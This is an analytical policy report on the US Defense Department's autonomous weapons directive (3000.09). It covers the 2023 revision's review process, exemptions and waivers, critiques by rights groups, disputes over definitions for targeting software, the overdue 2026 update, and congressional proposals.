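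The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets on their own after losing communications. The 2023 text leaves that rule out. An armed drone designed to choose its own targets in those circumstances would now count as autonomous and need the senior review unless another exemption applied, so some protection remains. Scharre's commentary does not mention the omission.

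Other changes make the policy stricter. Scharre calls the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential," and he welcomes the new check on risks to non-targets. He also says the geographic limit means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography." He is right, although the bounds depend on the commander's intentions and the directive sets no maximum.

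Human Rights Watch objects that testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work, whereas the 2012 text said testing would "ensure" that they do. Scharre agrees that the new wording is softer. However, the 2023 section on testing still says its purpose is to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, and no test could guarantee that. Human Rights Watch also fears that a new definition of "unintended engagement" excludes civilian harm from strikes on intended targets. This seems mistaken, because the definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage."

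Under the AI ethical principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The governable principle could matter a great deal for autonomous weapons because it calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." Taken literally, it would be hard to reconcile with Horowitz's missile that nobody can recall, unless the missile could detect a fault and shut itself down.

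The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group brings together representatives of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the department's AI and testing offices, and the Joint Staff. Military services and agencies can ask it whether a weapon needs the senior review and what problems the review might raise. Scharre says that before 2023 it wasn't clear where a program should go to ask. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure was meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers." The working group does not approve weapons itself. Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* wrongly says that the senior review will take the form of this group, although it also quotes Horowitz as saying that senior officials make the decision.

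### Horowitz's briefing and Defense One's account

Horowitz briefed reporters on January 25, 2023, the day the revision took effect. He called it "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense, and said the working group would "put the paper package together" for the officials. Courtney Albon, who covered the briefing for the trade publication C4ISRNET, quoted him describing "relatively minor clarifications and refinements." Horowitz attributed the timing to the department's ten-year rule for updating directives. A second official told the Pentagon's own news service that the update was "a clarification, not a major change" (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

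Defense One printed two of Horowitz's remarks about the directive's text. One was about new reviews for weapons that change after approval and for ordinary weapons that gain autonomous functions. The article splits the part about approved weapons into two sentences, which makes it sound as if every weapon needs another review after approval. He almost certainly meant that an approved weapon needs another review if it changes enough, as the directive provides. In the other remark, he said the department wanted the list of exemptions to be "clearly a list of exemptions" and not "a list of what you can or can't do."

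Both remarks describe real changes, but Defense One presents the biggest change as "a clearer statement" that the military can build and deploy lethal autonomous weapons safely and ethically, with a lot of oversight. No sentence in the directive says this. It is a fair inference from a policy that provides for approving such weapons and applies ethical principles to their AI, and it is close to what Allen told the site, but it is a weak account of what changed in the text.

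Scharre ranks the definition of a "specific target group" first among the revision's changes. Horowitz told reporters that "one of the biggest things" the document now accounted for was the expanded role of AI. The new exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles is arguably important too, since it reduces oversight of those weapons, but Defense One does not mention it.

The 2012 directive did not require senior review for supervised weapons that defended crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. Such weapons can use lethal force, and the Navy and Army already had them in Aegis and Patriot. The article also leaves out this exemption and the waiver when it says the 2012 rule let the military make lethal autonomous weapons "but only after" a senior review.

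Allen's CSIS paper, which the Defense One article quotes, includes the missing information that a weapon must either pass the review or "meet a qualifying exemption." Horowitz's second remark was also about the exemptions, but the article never says what they are. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* covered the same briefing and listed the exemptions in an update published the same day.

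## Whether the directive constrains lethal autonomous weapons

The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," as Horowitz said at the January 2023 briefing, according to Breaking Defense. But it could still constrain the military by slowing programs down, holding them to a higher standard of testing, or making particular people answerable for what they approve.

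It is hard to judge how much the directive slows programs. A weapon that needs the senior review cannot enter formal development or go to a combat unit until three senior officials agree, so one reluctant official can hold it up. But many weapons are exempt, and researchers can build and test prototypes without the review. The Pentagon has not publicly documented any review that could be used to measure the delay.

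The testing rules probably constrain these weapons more, because they also apply to exempt weapons and to weapons that receive a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance because of machine learning. But the rules contain no numerical thresholds, so a lenient tester and a strict one could both comply.

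The directive makes officials answerable for letting a weapon into service: three officials for each approval, and the deputy secretary for a waiver. It has no rule of its own for assigning blame if the weapon later kills the wrong people.

### The record of reviews

Defense One reported in January 2023 that no weapon had gone through the senior review, citing a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service. The research service was more careful, writing in a sentence quoted by Human Rights Watch that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the process, since the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon may have been reviewed without the service's analysts knowing.

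A Pentagon spokesperson was firmer in March 2019, telling Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." This is better evidence because it came from inside the department, but it only describes what the policy had required. Breaking Defense suggested that no review had been required either because no program had the features that trigger one, or because any program that did had received a waiver.

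A program might also have still been at the research stage, or a service might have redesigned a weapon to avoid the review. In the second case, the directive would have constrained the weapon without leaving any record of a review. The research stage probably explains much of the lack of reviews. As late as 2023, Breaking Defense described even the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, as experimental.

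The Pentagon later stopped giving even the answer it gave in 2019. On January 30, 2023, campaigners asked an official whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 version of the directive. According to Human Rights Watch, he replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems." He could have answered yes or no without identifying any weapon.

The closest thing to a disclosure came in August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy, whom DefenseScoop did not name, said of the review process, "We have started that," and added that the details were not unclassified. The expert also said that the department was putting the new text's rigor into practice. These remarks suggest that at least one weapon had entered the process, although "started" could mean only that a program had consulted the working group. Early that year, Harvard's International Human Rights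 Clinic had said that the review requirement appeared never to have been used.

Little has become public since. In the March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service primer, which no longer contains the sentence about reviews, the analyst Kelley Sayler writes that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

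Noah Tan, writing in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that July, knew of no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct Pentagon statement ruling it out. The directive sets out how officials approve weapons, not which ones they have approved. It is therefore a mistake to read it as saying that the military does not currently authorize such deployments, though Tan thinks that reading is natural.

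The congressional defense committees should know more than the public does. Section 1066 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary of defense to report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress later required the reports to cover legal reviews as well.

### A high bar and a clear path

People who have worked on the policy describe the review as demanding. Allen calls it "incredibly rigorous" in his CSIS paper. At a virtual event that Defense One hosted before the revision, Horowitz said the 2012 directive had "set the standard" for national policies on autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop. The list of things officials must verify supports the view that the review is demanding. But nobody outside the department can say whether officials have ever rejected a weapon or sent one back for more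 tests, so the public can judge the review only by its written requirements.

The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 emphasized that the new text made approval easier to get. Scharre said it was "putting in place the mechanics to actually execute these review processes." Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, drew a harsher conclusion from the same changes: "It's not a policy of self-restraint."

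These views are compatible, because a review can be easy to request and hard to pass. The old procedure may have constrained the military mainly by being obscure. If program managers thought the policy banned autonomous weapons, or did not know whom to ask, some may never have proposed one. Clearing up the confusion would remove that obstacle, as the Pentagon intended, but it would also bring more weapons before the officials who review them. Whether the 2023 text constrains the military more or less than the old one then depends on how often those officials refuse approval, which the Pentagon does not disclose.

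### The Human Rights Watch and Harvard critique

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic reviewed the 2023 directive together. One of their complaints is that officials can waive the senior review. They ask the Pentagon to limit waivers and be open about the process. When they wrote, no law required the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver.

Congress has since passed a law, section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, that requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. Each notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. PolicyRisk's *Notification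 Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* (2026) reproduces the provision as section 130g of title 10 of the US Code.

The Pentagon can notify Congress after a waiver has taken effect, so the law gives Congress no chance to block one in advance. The law also covers "any successor directive," so the Pentagon can't avoid the reporting requirement by renumbering its policy. But if the Pentagon abolished the senior review or widened the exemptions, it would have fewer waivers to report.

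Human Rights Watch and the clinic also object that the directive does nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. It permits sales and transfers abroad if they pass the existing checks on technology security and foreign disclosure. Those checks can block a sale, but they mainly protect American technology and secrets. The senior review covers doctrine, training and controls for the American forces that will use a weapon, but a foreign army might use the same weapon differently.

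Their broadest objection is that the directive bans no autonomous weapon outright. They want the United States to prohibit weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. Under the 2023 text, a weapon that selects people as targets needs the senior review, but the officials may approve it.

In reply, the US government argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage." Senior officials have also said that competitors might compel the United States to develop these weapons. The accuracy argument supports allowing weapons that have proved more accurate in tests, which would have to include cluttered places where people are hard to tell apart. It gives weaker support for refusing to prohibit any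 category of weapon. The argument about competitors would justify developing nearly any weapon that a rival builds.

A prohibition in the directive would bind only the Defense Department, and a later deputy secretary could delete it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic therefore ask for a national law and a treaty as well. They are less persuasive when they suggest that the revision weakened the policy by replacing "shall," which indicates a legal obligation, with "will." A Pentagon official told them that the change followed the department's style guide, and the guide does tell drafters not to use "shall."

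### Software that chooses the targets

Two articles from July 2026 raise a different concern, that the directive's definitions might miss the systems that matter most. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or munition, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs it. Such software combines data from many sensors, assigns targets to weapons, and may eventually decide when to fire.

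Bondar and Mande point to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map. It now takes in data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. People still make the decisions in a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike. Each drone needs three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande think only software can reduce that number.

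The software might escape review. In a hypothetical case, a program scans surveillance video, picks out a truck and sends its coordinates to a guided missile, which flies there and explodes. An official who examines only the missile sees an ordinary guided weapon, even though the program and the missile together have selected and engaged a target without an operator.

Under the directive's wording, this combination looks autonomous because no person selected the truck. But a program office could present the software as a separate product and claim the exclusion for systems that are not weapons.

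Bondar and Mande would close this gap by defining an autonomous weapon system as any "agent," whether in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That seems a sensible clarification. But they then say the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction," which is far broader and could include a program that sorts intelligence reports for a human analyst. They also want the military to build this software faster and start experimenting with autonomy in its exercises, so their aim is not to hold the military back.

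Tan prefers to tighten the existing definitions. In one of his examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Tan adds that it is also unclear how far the commander is responsible if the drones hit the wrong vehicles.

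The directive's rule on breaking off or asking for more input might determine what the drones should do, but it does not determine whether the swarm was semi-autonomous. Program officials need to know this before development begins, because a semi-autonomous swarm would be exempt from the senior review.

Tan also describes weapons that people use with less autonomy than the technology allows. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. An American weapon that kept an autonomous mode would not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption just because an operator made that decision in practice.

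The two articles' positions are closer than Tan's title suggests. He too wants the update to address AI that plans operations and proposes courses of action to commanders. His narrower approach has the advantage of keeping a definition that program managers have used since 2012. But adding examples of target groups would not by itself bring the software in the truck case under review, because the Pentagon would have to state that it examines the software and the missile together.

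### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days from June 5, until September 3, to issue an updated directive, much less time than the department's normal schedule allows.

President Trump did not order the department to drop the senior review, and the aims he set are in tension. Agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," and an impatient official might count two extra rounds of approval as such barriers. Agencies must also ensure that AI systems are controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." If the Pentagon applied that definition literally to weapons, the new text would be stricter than the old one, because nobody can correct a missile that is flying without communications.

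In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Sen. Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an accident could lead an ally to restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked the Pentagon to tell him by June 26 whether it had assessed this danger, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and which staff were working to prevent civilian harm.

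In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from the same month, a Pentagon official responded to the wider concern by saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" whenever the military relies on autonomy. The directive contains no such statement. More than three years after revising the directive to clear up this confusion, the department was still misdescribing its policy to the press. When NOTUS published its report, Gallego had not heard back from Hegseth's office.

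As of December 6, 2026, three months after the deadline, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version, and no news of an update's release seems to have appeared. The Pentagon could have signed an update without publishing it, because the law does not require it to release the next version as it did the 2023 text. Section 251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 does require the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can sue to enforce the deadline.

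### What Congress might add

The laws Congress has passed about the directive require the Pentagon to report on it. They do not limit any weapon or protect the senior review from repeal. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law or restrict funding for autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would put the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For autonomous weapons in general, it would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow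 manual control.

If those design rules applied to every autonomous weapon, they would constrain the military much more than the directive does. Horowitz's missile that nobody can recall would fail them, and so would a loitering munition like the Harpy unless its crew could call off the attack. However, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

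The House Armed Services Committee's less detailed version directs the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind and leaves it more discretion. Liang was unsure whether the Senate rules would reach final passage. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still favored a law on the human role in decisions to use force, and such a law would at least stay in effect after a change of deputy secretary.

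### Defense One on the new command

Defense One's reports from July to October 2026 cover the people and offices that will buy and command unmanned weapons. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The headline refers to "new oversight" of autonomous systems, but this oversight differs from the senior review because a portfolio manager runs a group of acquisition programs. Many unmanned weapons are also controlled by a human pilot over a radio link.

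On September 30, Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported plans for what would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service would set up a component of the command. None of the three headlines or summaries mentions Directive 3000.09.

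DefenseScoop's account of the command's first deadlines also does not mention the directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that calls for nominating a commander by January 7 and beginning initial operations by October 1, 2027. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned weapons in large numbers. Its planners want powers like those of a military service, and they wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate.

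The directive would still apply to the command, as it does to all combatant commands and the services. Most of the drones the command buys may not need the senior review, because a person will fly them or choose their targets. But jamming can cut the link to that person, and the obvious remedy is to build drones that can select targets without an operator. Each new weapon of that kind would need the senior review unless it fits an exemption or gets a waiver.
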